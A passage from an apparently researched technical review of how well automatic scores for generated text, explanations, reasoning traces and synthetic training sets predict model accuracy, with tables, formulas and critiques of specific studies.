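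The dashed lines in the plots are the study's best evidence that dataset difficulty isn't the whole explanation. They compare stories with rules on the same dataset, which keeps its difficulty and number of options constant. The researchers report that the relation was positive on most datasets, but they don't say how many. Stories also differ from rules in length and style, not just plausibility.

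### Accuracy the models already had

Stories raised Vicuna's accuracy on QASC by 13.4 points but lowered it on CODAH, a test of completing sentences sensibly, from 58.38% to 56.45%. CODAH still counts as the better result in a correlation with accuracy, because accuracy on QASC reached only 40.53%.

This is a general problem in the data. A model's accuracy without the text explains almost all the variation in its accuracy with the text. The two correlate at 0.966 across the 168 combinations of dataset, model and kind of text.

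That fact restricts what the 0.612 can mean. For any three quantities x, y and z, the correlation between x and z must lie in the range

r(x,y) · r(y,z) ± √( (1 − r(x,y)²)(1 − r(y,z)²) )

If the published correlation covers these 168 points, Vera's ratings must have a correlation of between 0.39 and 0.80 with how accurately the models answer without reading the rated texts. The most likely reason is that familiar situations make questions easier and stories more plausible.

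Accuracy gain would be a better outcome, but the published figure is almost no help in estimating it, because gain correlates with accuracy at only −0.11 across the 168 combinations. By the same formula, the correlation between Vera's rating and the gain could be anything from −0.85 to 0.72, so higher-rated stories may have helped either more or less than lower-rated ones.

### What Vera was rating

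Vera's training data overlaps with 17 of the 28 datasets, which could bias the correlation if Vera rates text on familiar subjects higher. That alone would produce a positive correlation only if the models were also more accurate on those datasets, but their accuracy with stories was similar, averaging 60.2% on the 17 datasets and 59.6% on the other 11. The overlap could still matter if Vera rates stories higher when they contain the benchmarks' official answers. Calculating the correlation separately for the other 11 datasets would be a simple check.

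The length of the texts is a more serious concern, because Vera is meant for single statements. Liu and colleagues cut statements off at 128 tokens during training, and many of ChatGPT's stories are probably longer than that. Vera can still do well on longer input. It reached 85.9% on HellaSwag, where the median statement has 103 tokens, but there it only has to rank four endings to the same scene. Rating one story on its own is harder, because Vera may miss a single absurd detail among several ordinary sentences.

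Bian and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems. They warn that both scores come from models with biases, and that Vera may give higher scores to statements that resemble the knowledge bases it was trained on. They also found that some questions in the datasets don't concern common sense or can't be answered from the information given.

### Negation

Three datasets require a model to recognise that something is false or absurd. CommonsenseQA 2.0 and Com2Sense ask whether a statement is correct, and ComVE asks which of two statements goes against common sense. Here are the accuracies, in percent:

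| Dataset | ChatGPT: none / stories / rules | Vicuna: none / stories / rules | Alpaca: none / stories / rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | 64.9 / 63.2 / 70.1 | 50.7 / 50.1 / 53.4 | 48.4 / 49.0 / 49.6 |
| Com2Sense | 70.5 / 66.3 / 75.5 | 52.3 / 53.2 / 55.7 | 49.7 / 50.5 / 50.4 |
| ComVE | 92.3 / 87.2 / 94.7 | 49.9 / 48.6 / 53.7 | 52.8 / 56.9 / 54.1 |

ChatGPT lost accuracy with stories on all three datasets and gained with rules. Vicuna also did better with rules, but Alpaca improved with them on only one of the three datasets.

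Most of Vicuna's errors were incorrect "yes" answers, which made up 69.1% of its errors on CommonsenseQA 2.0 and 90.2% on Com2Sense. Since about half of the Com2Sense statements are false, Vicuna must have accepted more than 80% of the false ones. It also accepted roughly 90% of the true ones, so its answers barely depended on whether the statement was true.

The stories behind the wrong "yes" answers had significantly lower Vera ratings than those behind the wrong "no" answers (p < 0.003). The researchers' explanation is that a false statement in the question leads the model to invent a false story, partly because training text rarely contains negative facts such as "a stapler isn't used for sewing". For example, one Com2Sense statement has Beth finishing a 20-mile drive in under five minutes, which would take an average speed of more than 240 miles per hour, so a story in which she does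 it is also implausible.

This is some of the study's most detailed evidence that implausible stories accompany wrong answers, but it doesn't show that the stories cause the errors. A model that answers "yes" to nearly everything will fail on false statements with or without a story. The comparison is also between two kinds of wrong answer rather than between right and wrong answers. On these yes/no questions, a low rating is useful because it suggests that the answer is "no", and a filter that discards the story loses that information.

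ComVE has the reverse problem. In one question, the model must choose which statement goes against common sense, that the cleaner is in charge of a shop's money or that the cashier is. A plausible story about a cashier counting the money describes the wrong answer.

### From datasets to single texts

Choosing between texts requires a score that works on individual items, and the correlations across datasets don't measure whether it does. *Beyond Factuality* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reports item-level figures for a similar task. In that study, FLAN-T5, LLaMA and ChatGPT wrote background knowledge for 500 factual questions and 500 turns of conversation. One model checked each text's sentences against evidence from a search, and another estimated the text's relevance to the question.

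They compared these scores with two outcomes. Validity is whether the final answer was factually correct. Helpfulness is how much the text improved the model's prediction of the correct answer compared with unrelated text. The table gives Somers' D, a rank correlation similar to Kendall's τ but with a different treatment of ties.

| Score | Validity, questions | Validity, conversation | Helpfulness, questions | Helpfulness, conversation |
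|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual support | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| Relevance | −0.02 | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

Somers' D isn't on the same scale as Pearson's r, so these figures aren't directly comparable with 0.612 and 0.226. Truth again ranks ahead of relevance, but every correlation is weak. The strongest, 0.24, may be inflated because in conversations the same kind of evidence check produced both the score and the outcome.

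An example from the study suggests why the truth of a generated text matters so little to answer accuracy on average. When asked who wrote the song "The Glory of Love", LLaMA produced a text that correctly named Billy Hill but made mistakes about later recordings, and the final answer was right. FLAN-T5's text named Irving Berlin, and the answer was wrong. Only an error in the detail being asked about does much harm, but other errors also lower a factuality score.

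Chen and colleagues also tested whether selecting higher-scoring text improves answers. ChatGPT wrote five texts for each query, and the researchers kept the one with the highest weighted total of four scores, including factual support and relevance. Helpfulness rose from 0.146 to 0.209, but the validity of the answers rose by less than one percentage point, from 43.45% to 44.28%.

### False text and off-topic text

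Bian and colleagues argue that Vera's rating correlated more strongly than similarity did because a false story gives the model wrong information, while a story that drifts off topic merely fails to help. The hand-labelled statements from generated knowledge prompting fit this explanation. Most of the statements that misled the model were false, and Liu and colleagues found that 95% of those that corrected an answer were factual.

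Experiments that change the text are stronger evidence than correlations. In *Relevant or Random*, Qin, Xia and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write its own worked examples before solving a problem, and varied how relevant the examples had to be. The table shows results for MATH, a set of competition problems. The researchers checked 50 examples of each kind by hand, then replaced the solutions with GPT-4's, which were mostly correct.

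| Examples requested | Cosine similarity to the problem | Correct examples (%) | Accuracy with original solutions (%) | Accuracy with GPT-4's solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant problems | 0.41 | 62 | 37.0 | 44.4 |
| Problems "not applicable" to this one | 0.28 | 72 | 39.8 | 41.2 |
| Random maths problems | 0.20 | 86 | 39.2 | 40.0 |

The relevant examples were the most similar to the problem but the least useful, apparently because they were harder and GPT-3.5 got more of them wrong. When GPT-4 supplied the solutions instead, they were the most useful. Filtering GPT-3.5's examples by similarity alone would have favoured those most likely to contain mistakes.

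On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 scored higher after writing examples about biology (75.3%, with a similarity of 0.06) than after writing relevant ones (71.5%, with a similarity of 0.54). Relevant examples did best on five tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, where they averaged 63.2%, compared with 56.4% to 61.9% for the other kinds. False content did little harm on MATH, where replacing the answers in the examples with random numbers lowered accuracy by less than two points.

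These results support the view that correctness can matter more than closeness to the question, though worked maths examples are very different from stories. They don't show that drift explains the low correlation of 0.226. The similarity score came from BERT-large, whose vectors tend to cluster in a few directions, so the score may be a poor measure of relevance. If only a quarter of the score's variation reflected relevance and the rest were noise, a true correlation of 0.45 would appear as about 0.23.

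### A more recent test of Vera

No one appears to have published a replication of the 28-dataset correlations with models from 2025 or 2026. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest recent test. It used Vera to rate explanations of answers about images. Three models that process both images and text answered 500 questions from each of three benchmarks. On average, explanations of correct answers were rated only 0.011 higher than explanations of incorrect ones, and the difference was statistically significant in one of the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

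In one case, a model answered that a photo showed noon and cited a clock and the position of the shadows. Vera rated the explanation 0.88, but the correct answer was "afternoon". The explanation is plausible, and Vera has no access to the photo. The models wrote most of their explanations after answering, so those explanations could not have affected the answers. The study therefore tests whether Vera can detect a wrong answer from a plausible explanation, not whether plausible text improves the next answer.

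## Scores for explanations and reasoning steps

How reliably a good explanation indicates that a model's answer is right depends on what "good" means. An explanation can read well, it can be valid, meaning that each step follows from the question or from earlier steps, and it can end in the right answer. Explanations often have some of these properties without the others. In this invented example, a shop sells pens at three for £2, and the question is what 12 pens cost.

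| Explanation | Reads well | Valid | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Twelve pens make four sets of three, and four sets at £2 each cost £8." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "12/3=4, 4*2: 8" | No | Yes | Yes |
| "A pen normally costs £1 and the offer saves £1 on every three, so 12 pens cost £12 − £4 = £8." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "Three pens cost £2, so 12 pens cost 12 × £2 = £24." | Yes | No | No |

The explanation with the £1 pens is invalid because the question never gives the normal price. A readability filter would keep it along with the wrong answer and drop the terse but valid working.

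Gulati, Miranda and colleagues (2025), in *Putnam-AXIOM*, give an example from a university mathematics competition. The problem asks for the size |z| of a complex number that satisfies a certain equation. The model assumed that |z| is 1, rewrote the equation, found it hard to solve, and then concluded from its assumption that |z| is 1. The argument is circular, even though the value is correct.

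### The ROSCOE suite

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, introduced 18 automatic scores for step-by-step explanations. Every score runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. Some need only the question and the explanation, while others also need a reference explanation. The scores belong to four families:

| Family | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic alignment | Matches each step with the most similar sentence in the question or reference | Faithfulness-Step: how close the steps are to the question |
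| Semantic similarity | Compares whole texts, or one step with another, by the cosine of their vectors | Informativeness-Chain: how close the whole explanation is to the question |
| Logical inference | Uses a classifier to estimate the probability that two sentences contradict each other | Self-Consistency: 1 minus the highest such probability for any two steps |
| Language coherence | Measures fluency and grammar | Perplexity-Step: high when the steps are predictable to GPT-2 |

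Faithfulness-Step shows how the embedding-based scores work. Let h₁ to h_N be the vectors of the steps and s₁ to s_T those of the sentences in the question. Each step receives an alignment value based on its closest sentence, and the score is the average:

aᵢ = ( 1 + max over j of cos(hᵢ, sⱼ) ) / 2

Faithfulness-Step = (1/N) Σ aᵢ

With the three-number vectors from the frozen bottle example, the statement that water expands has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with the question, and the statement about sand has 0.44. Their alignment values are 0.94 and 0.72, so an explanation made of these two steps scores 0.83. As with plain cosine similarity, a step that copies a sentence from the question gets a perfect score of 1. Self-Consistency has a different weakness, since an explanation can be wrong throughout without contradicting itself.

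Golovneva and colleagues designed and validated ROSCOE as a measure of reasoning, separate from the final answer. In one set of tests, they damaged correct explanations, for example by removing a step or changing a number, and checked whether the scores reflected the damage. In another, five experts marked errors in model-written explanations. The researchers used Somers' D to measure how well the scores agreed with the error labels. For a yes-or-no label, Somers' D equals 2 × AUROC − 1.

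On most datasets, the best scores separated damaged explanations from undamaged ones almost perfectly. On the five datasets with expert labels, the best result for the semantic similarity family ranged from 0.41 to 0.82, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.91. These are maximums over several types of error, so a score chosen in advance would usually do worse. Some of these errors, such as bad grammar, repetition and redundant steps, don't necessarily affect the answer, so good agreement with the labels doesn't establish that a score predicts answer accuracy.

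The scores also vary between datasets. A cut-off of about 0.95 on Informativeness-Chain identified explanations with repeated steps in one dataset but would have flagged nearly every explanation in another, including the undamaged ones.

### A direct test against final answers

Gulati and colleagues tested the ROSCOE scores against answer accuracy. They used the easier MATH problems because most models solved too few of the team's own 522 competition problems. They ran 15 open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on the seven subjects in MATH and correlated each score with the models' accuracy within each subject. Each data point is one model's average on one subject, so this is a generator-level test.

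They also proposed an alternative, teacher-forced accuracy. In teacher forcing, the model reads the question and the beginning of a reference solution and predicts the next token. Whatever it predicts, it then reads the true token and predicts the one after that. If the reference solution has N tokens s₁ to s_N and the predictions are ŝ₁ to ŝ_N, then

teacher-forced accuracy = (1/N) Σ 1[ŝᵢ = sᵢ]

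where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose the reference is "4 × 2 = 8" and each symbol is one token. A model that predicts "+" instead of "×" but gets everything else right scores 0.8, because the true "×" replaces its mistake before it continues.

The table gives the size of the correlation with final-answer accuracy for four of the seven subjects, and the average over all seven.

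| Score | Algebra | Intermediate algebra | Number theory | Precalculus | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher-forced accuracy | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Informativeness-Chain (whole explanation and question) | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Semantic Coverage-Chain (whole explanation and reference) | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Perplexity-Step | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
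| Faithfulness | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |

Teacher-forced accuracy had the strongest correlation with answer accuracy in every subject. Among the ROSCOE scores, the two that compare whole texts did best on average, while Faithfulness was almost unrelated to accuracy. The ranking also varied by subject, with Perplexity-Step second in algebra and nearly last in intermediate algebra. Perplexity-Step's average of 0.225 matches the seven published figures only if the precalculus figure has the opposite sign, so fluent steps apparently went with higher accuracy in some subjects and lower accuracy in another.

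The direction of the correlation is uncertain for the better scores too, because the published figures show only its size. The full results put a minus sign before every ROSCOE score, as they do before perplexity, for which lower is better. If the researchers reversed Informativeness-Chain to make its correlation positive, then models whose solutions were more similar to the problem were less accurate, perhaps because weak models restate the problem. A filter that kept the most similar solutions would then favour the weaker models.

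Gulati and colleagues report intervals of ±0.02 for teacher-forced accuracy and ±0.05 for Informativeness-Chain. These intervals are narrow because they roughly reflect the spread across subjects, but all seven subjects share the same 15 models. With 15 independent points, a correlation of 0.66 has a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.88, and a correlation of 0.53 has one from 0.02 to 0.82.

Unlike the other scores, teacher-forced accuracy measures how well a model predicts someone else's solution, not the quality of what the model writes itself. It could help someone choose a model to write explanations, but not choose between two explanations from that model.

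### Differences between models

On the Putnam-AXIOM problems, the correlation between teacher-forced accuracy and final-answer accuracy was 0.52. Gemma-7B had the highest teacher-forced accuracy, 0.784, but solved only 4.6% of the problems, the same share as its instruction-tuned version, which scored 0.702. Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct scored 0.758 and solved 11.5%, the most of these open models. Further training can weaken the correlation because it changes how a model writes, which can make its predictions match a reference solution less often without making it worse at mathematics.

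The correlation also depends heavily on one model. Across the published scores of 14 open models, leaving out the weakest, Gemma-2B-Instruct, lowers it from about 0.49 to 0.24.

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) recommends calculating correlations within each model and then looking for patterns that recur across models, because models have different writing styles. In nearly all the models it tested, deeper chains of reasoning correlated with higher accuracy on mathematics problems. Other features had no consistent relation with accuracy. For example, the timing of a model's review of its own work seemed to depend mostly on that model's style.

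Logical coherence doesn't appear to predict correctness reliably either. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) found a correlation of −0.08 between the two over 28 data points. The most coherent model, the small Phi-2, was the least correct. With so few points, the 95% interval runs from about −0.44 to 0.30, which rules out a strong positive relation but not a modest one.

If a score for explanations tracked answer accuracy, it should rise when models are given the answer in advance. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026) tested this with four models and found no consistent improvement. ROSCOE scores rose for all four on CosmosQA, a test about everyday situations, but quality fell for all four on the school maths problems in GSM8K. A separate check of individual steps found no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons. The scores may well have been right about the explanations,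 since knowing the answer doesn't give a model the steps that lead to it.

### What people find plausible

In some studies, people's plausibility ratings are related to accuracy, but how strongly depends on what they rate. In *On Advances in Text Generation from Images Beyond Captioning*, Palaskar, Bhagia and colleagues (2022) trained models to answer questions about film scenes in full sentences and explain their answers. To mark an answer automatically, they found which of four multiple-choice options shared the most words with it, and counted the answer as right if that option was correct. For 600 questions, five people also rated whether the answer was likely. The Spearman correlation between this proxy for accuracy and the plausibility ratings was 0.56.

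Both measures concern the answer, so the correlation doesn't test explanations. It was probably not calculated from individual answers. A correlation of 0.56 over 600 answers would have a p-value far smaller than the reported p < 0.028, which fits about 15 data points. Each point may therefore be the average for one version of a model.

In the same study, ratings of explanations didn't always rise with accuracy. In a task about whether a picture supports a statement, giving the model image features raised its accuracy from 67.6% to 74.7%, while the average plausibility of its explanations went from 65.4 to 65.2 out of 100. On the film scenes, proxy accuracy and explanation plausibility both improved. But people rated explanations only where the answer was correct, so the ratings can't show whether plausibility separates right answers from wrong ones.

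In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) compared people's ratings of reasoning with its effect on other models. They removed any stated answer from one model's reasoning about a medical calculation and gave the rest to five models. They measured accuracy as the share of correct final answers, and consistency as how often the models agreed with each other. Fifteen researchers in computing or healthcare then rated reasoning from four set-ups on how clear it was, how easy it was to follow, and how confident they were that they understood it.

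Ratings rose with both measures, but more clearly with consistency. This is weak evidence because the comparison has only four data points and accuracy hardly varied. The five models averaged between 38% and 40% with the reasoning from each set-up, so even a perfect judge of accuracy would have found little difference between the set-ups.

Agreement between models is a poor substitute for accuracy. Sharing reasoning raised agreement from 25% to as much as 66%, partly because the models converged on the same wrong answers. GPT-OSS-20B answered 45% of the questions correctly with no written reasoning, but only 24% after reading a much smaller model's reasoning. When Pal and colleagues trained another small model by reinforcement learning, agreement among models reading its reasoning rose from 11% to 39%, but their accuracy stayed at about 30%.

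Pal and colleagues had good reason to remove stated answers. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gave two models reasoning in which either the steps or the final answer line was wrong. The models were right 95% and 99% of the time when only the steps were wrong, but 40% and 35% of the time when only the answer line was wrong. If a text states an answer, a score for the quality of its steps may miss the part that most affects the answer of a model reading it.

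### Plausible explanations that mislead judges

Many filters use a model as a judge, and a plausible explanation can change its verdict on a wrong answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that process both images and text. Each model saw an image, a question and an answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers varied the explanation but kept the answers the same. The table gives average rejection rates and two automatic scores for the explanations, perplexity and entailment. Lower perplexity means more predictable text, and entailment is the estimated probability that the explanation supports the answer.

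| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) | Perplexity | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 23.3 | – | – |
| Plain justification | 29.7 | 12.6 | 45 | 0.70 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6 | 11.7 | 53 | 0.49 |
| Deliberately persuasive | 29.9 | 12.6 | 59–60 | 0.60 |

An ordinary justification misled the judges about as much as a persuasive one. The judges also accepted more correct answers, so overall accuracy fell by less than two points, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%.

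Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to separate two possible causes. Let R_w and R_r be the rejection rates for wrong and right answers, and let z convert a rate to its position on the normal curve. Then

discriminability d′ = z(R_w) − z(R_r)

criterion c = ½ ( z(R_w) + z(R_r) )

Explanations lowered judges' criterion by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, meaning that judges accepted answers more readily. The explanations did not clearly change discriminability, which measures how well a judge separates right answers from wrong ones. If every candidate comes with an equally plausible explanation, this shift, like poor calibration, does more harm to a filter that keeps every answer a judge accepts than to one that keeps only the top tenth.

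The judges did respond to content. All 14 were more likely to reject an answer when its explanation was borrowed from another question, while empty phrases about "key visual elements" had little effect. Fluency scores would not have shown these differences. The empty phrases had the lowest perplexity, 32, and the borrowed explanations had 53, about the same as genuine step-by-step reasoning. Entailment scores did flag both, at below 0.04, but entailment measures only whether an explanation supports its answer, and a good argument for a wrong answer does that too.

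Some recent models resisted the effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected 61.5% of wrong answers when shown no explanation and between 63.5% and 67.7% when shown one. But even on a set of easier questions, which the judges themselves answered correctly 93% of the time on average, persuasive explanations lowered the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

### Correct and readable steps as training data

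The steps that a model writes before answering, often called a trace, can also serve as training data for a student model. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, trained students on questions with correct answers and varied only the traces. One dataset, CoTemp QA, asks about events that overlap in time, such as where someone worked while also employed at a certain university. A correct trace names the kind of overlap and the relevant fact. An incorrect trace gives the wrong kind of overlap and an irrelevant fact, then the right answer. These are the students' accuracies on new questions, in percent:

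| Dataset | Student | No traces | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTemp QA | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| CoTemp QA | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| MARCO (web searches) | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| MARCO | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| bAbI (short reasoning puzzles) | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
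| bAbI | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

*Position* (2025), which argues against treating traces as a record of reasoning, describes incorrect traces as outperforming correct ones, but they did so in only three of the seven comparisons. Correct traces did better in the other four, and averaged about half a percentage point better across all seven. In five comparisons, student models trained without any traces did better than those trained on correct ones. On these tasks, a filter that perfectly separated correct traces from incorrect ones would have helped little on average and could have done harm.

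Results differ on harder problems. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on artificial school maths problems in which a program can check every step. Training problems needed up to 15 operations, and some test problems needed more. A model that always answers zero scores about 15%.

| Traces used in training | Accuracy, up to 15 operations (%) | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
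|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Taken from another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

Scrambling makes a passage unreadable but keeps its names and numbers. Light scrambling didn't reduce accuracy, even though none of the resulting traces passed the checker. Traces from other problems were worse than no traces, and at 15 operations they left accuracy nearly 80 points below that of valid traces. A useful trace therefore doesn't have to be readable or strictly valid, but on hard problems it needs information about the problem.

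*Beyond Semantics* (2025) partly conflicts with this. In its experiments, models trained on traces unrelated to their problems did about as well as models trained on correct ones, and better on unfamiliar kinds of problem. Those experiments used mazes, where the trace may matter less. The two studies and the work by Bhambri and colleagues come largely from the same research group, so they aren't fully independent.

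Models trained only on valid traces can still produce invalid ones. In the experiment by Puduppully and colleagues, 0.5% of right answers had invalid traces on problems with 15 operations, and 31.6% did on the hardest problems, which had 23. A perfect validity filter would therefore discard almost a third of the right answers to the hardest problems. Just over half of the invalid traces on those problems failed only because a step used the wrong quantity from the problem, so a check of form and arithmetic alone would miss them. The answer can still be right after such a mistake if the wrong quantity happens to equal the correct one.

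Readability was an even worse guide in the study by Bhambri and colleagues. They trained student models on long traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, on summaries and explanations of those traces, and on short correct traces. The R1 traces gave the highest accuracy for every student but one, and the short correct traces gave the lowest. A hundred people, 25 for each kind of text, then rated how well the text helped them understand the model's conclusion. R1's traces scored 3.3 out of 5 and the short correct ones 4.9. Choosing training data by these ratings would have favoured the least useful set. The comparison doesn't show that harder text makes better training data, because R1's traces are also much longer and contain more worked reasoning.

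## Scores for whole synthetic training sets

A score for choosing between training sets has to reflect repetition and coverage as well as the quality of each text. A thousand copies of "Water expands when it turns to ice" would get a high average commonsense rating, but a student model would learn only one fact from them.

An intrinsic score measures a property of the text, such as the size of its vocabulary or how similar its examples are to each other. Extrinsic evaluation means training a student model on the text and measuring its accuracy on questions that people have labelled. Many tasks lack such questions, especially in less widely used languages, so researchers want to know whether an intrinsic score can predict the extrinsic result.

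Studies of this kind usually give every student model the same test, so a correlation can't come from differences in question difficulty, as it could across the 28 commonsense datasets.

### Testing generators on each other's data

*RoSE* (Cegin, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing which language model should write training data. Six open models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, wrote examples in 11 languages, from English to Telugu and Welsh, for three classification tasks: identifying a text's sentiment, its topic, and what a user wants from a virtual assistant. This gave 33 combinations of task and language. Each model wrote 100 examples per label after seeing ten human examples. The researchers then trained a small classifier on each model's examples and tested it on human data.

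The choice of generator could matter a lot. On Hebrew topic classification, the classifier had an F1 score of 72.9 when trained on data from Llama-3-70B and 46.6 when trained on data from Qwen2.5-14B. F1 resembles accuracy but balances missed cases against false alarms for each label.

The method that Cegin and colleagues propose, RoSE, replaces the human test data with synthetic data from the other generators. If there are K generators, the score of generator g is

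RoSE(g) = 1/(K − 1) · Σ over h ≠ g of F1(classifier trained on g's data, tested on h's data)

The table compares RoSE with simpler methods. The loss is the F1 on human data of a classifier trained on the best generator's data, minus the F1 of one trained on the chosen generator's data. The losses are averages over the 11 languages.

| Choose the generator with | Best generator found (of 33) | Top three found (of 33) | Average loss |
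|---|---|---|---|
| The highest RoSE score | 20 | 15 | 0.76 |
| The most parameters | 12 | 0 | 2.52 |
| The highest average cosine distance between examples | 7 | 8 | 4.17 |
| The most valid examples | 7 | 0 | 4.70 |
| The most varied word pairs | 5 | 2 | 5.00 |
| The least predictable mix of words | 4 | 2 | 4.58 |
| The clearest separation between labels | 4 | 2 | 6.73 |
| The most distinct words for its length | 3 | 4 | 5.78 |
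| Random choice | 5 | 2 | 4.59 |

The runner-up was parameter count, which doesn't use the text and always selects Llama-3-70B. That model was the best generator in 8 of the 11 languages for topics, but in only 2 for each of the other tasks. Without it among the candidates, choosing the largest model gave a loss of 5.78 points, worse than choosing at random, while the loss for RoSE was 1.26. Cosine distance, the best of the text scores, reduced the loss by less than half a point compared with random choice.

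RoSE scores had an average correlation of about 0.6 with results on human data. Like a direct test, RoSE trains a classifier on every generator's data, so it takes nearly as much computation. Its only saving is that it doesn't need a labelled test set, so it is closer to extrinsic evaluation than to a proxy score that takes little computation.

RoSE also depends on the synthetic test data being realistic. When the generators were given no human examples, three of the simpler methods beat it. A mistake that most generators share could also distort its scores. If five of them label sarcastic praise as positive, the one that labels it correctly will lose points.

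### Measuring the distance to real data

Sometimes researchers have a few real inputs without labels, such as questions that users have typed. Chen and Zhong (2025), in *SynQuE*, tested whether such a sample is enough to rank synthetic training sets. One of their scores is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD². It uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two embedding vectors are:

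MMD² = average k(real, real) + average k(synthetic, synthetic) − 2 · average k(real, synthetic)

The result is 0 if the two sets are identical and grows as they move apart. In an invented example, the real sample consists of two texts with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table gives MMD² for three synthetic sets under each of two kernels.

| Synthetic set | k = x · y | k = (1 + x · y)² |
|---|---|---|
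| (1, 0) twice | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| (0.5, 0.5) twice | 0 | 0.25 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |

The simple kernel compares only the average vectors, so its score doesn't reflect that the second set repeats one text. Chen and Zhong used a polynomial kernel, which also compares how the texts are spread out.

They tested three other embedding scores. Proxy-A-distance trains a classifier to tell real from synthetic texts, and a set scores well if the classifier often fails. Mauve measures two problems in one score, synthetic text that looks unrealistic and real text that the synthetic set doesn't cover. Mean distance to medoid sorts a synthetic set into clusters and averages the distance from each text to the most central text in its cluster. It measures diversity and doesn't use the real sample.

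### Lens

Chen and Zhong also propose Lens, which uses language models instead of embeddings. It works as follows:

1. A reasoning model reads samples of real and synthetic text and lists their similarities and differences. It describes the differences in both directions, because the order of comparison affects what it notices.
2. A second model rates from 0 to 4 how likely each text is to be real, and separately how likely it is to be synthetic. It does this once with each list of differences.
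3. The program divides each rating by the average that real texts received for the same question, which corrects for a model's preference for certain ratings.
4. It divides the adjusted "real" rating by the sum of the adjusted "real" and "synthetic" ratings, then averages the results for the two lists.

Suppose a synthetic text gets 3 for "real", where real texts average 3, and 2 for "synthetic", where real texts average 1. Dividing each rating by the real-text average gives 1 and 2, so the result for that list is 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33. If the other list gives 0.50, the text's score is the average of the two, about 0.42. Lens calculates a corresponding error score for each real text, and the final score is the average over all texts. A high score means that the second model does poorly at telling the sets apart.

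### How well the scores chose training sets

The table shows each score's Spearman correlation with the performance of models trained on the synthetic sets. It also gives the average performance, in percent, of models trained on the three sets that each score ranked highest. The tasks are judging the sentiment of financial tweets, turning questions into SQL database queries, and navigating websites.

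| Score | Tweets: correlation | Tweets: top three | SQL: correlation | SQL: top three | Web: correlation | Web: top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD² | 0.45 | 54.7 | 0.41 | 42.9 | −0.02 | 26.5 |
| Proxy-A-distance | 0.53 | 55.3 | 0.46 | 42.0 | 0.11 | 25.7 |
| Mauve | 0.53 | 54.6 | 0.55 | 43.8 | −0.09 | 26.3 |
| Mean distance to medoid | 0.68 | 54.2 | 0.48 | 43.0 | −0.11 | 25.8 |
| Lens (32-billion-parameter rater) | 0.38 | 52.0 | 0.46 | 42.0 | 0.15 | 26.3 |
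| Average of all sets | – | 49.6 | – | 37.8 | – | 25.8 |

On the first two tasks, selecting training sets by any of the scores gave better results than the average set. For an SQL database about an app store, selecting by MMD² or Mauve raised accuracy from 30.4% to 38.4%. For a database about films, selecting by mean distance to medoid raised it from 37.3% to 46.9%. Averaged over all three databases, the gains were 4 to 6 points. The SQL correlations are imprecise because each database has only eight training sets, one for each combination of four kinds of prompt and two generators. With eight sets, a Pearson correlation of 0.7 has a 95% interval from about 0 to 0.94.

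Web navigation was much harder to predict. Its inputs include long descriptions of pages and past actions, which a single vector may summarise poorly. Chen and Zhong recommend Lens for such tasks. It had the highest correlation, but this was only 0.15, and the three sets selected with Lens were no better than those selected with MMD². On a fourth task, image classification, the average correlation was 0.33 for MMD² and −0.30 for mean distance to medoid, so more varied synthetic images tended to go with worse results.

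### Why the two studies differ

Embedding scores barely beat random choice in the study by Cegin and colleagues but were useful on two of the text tasks in SynQuE. Part of the reason may be that comparing synthetic text with real text reveals errors that measuring diversity misses. For example, a generator could write varied tweets that look nothing like financial news.

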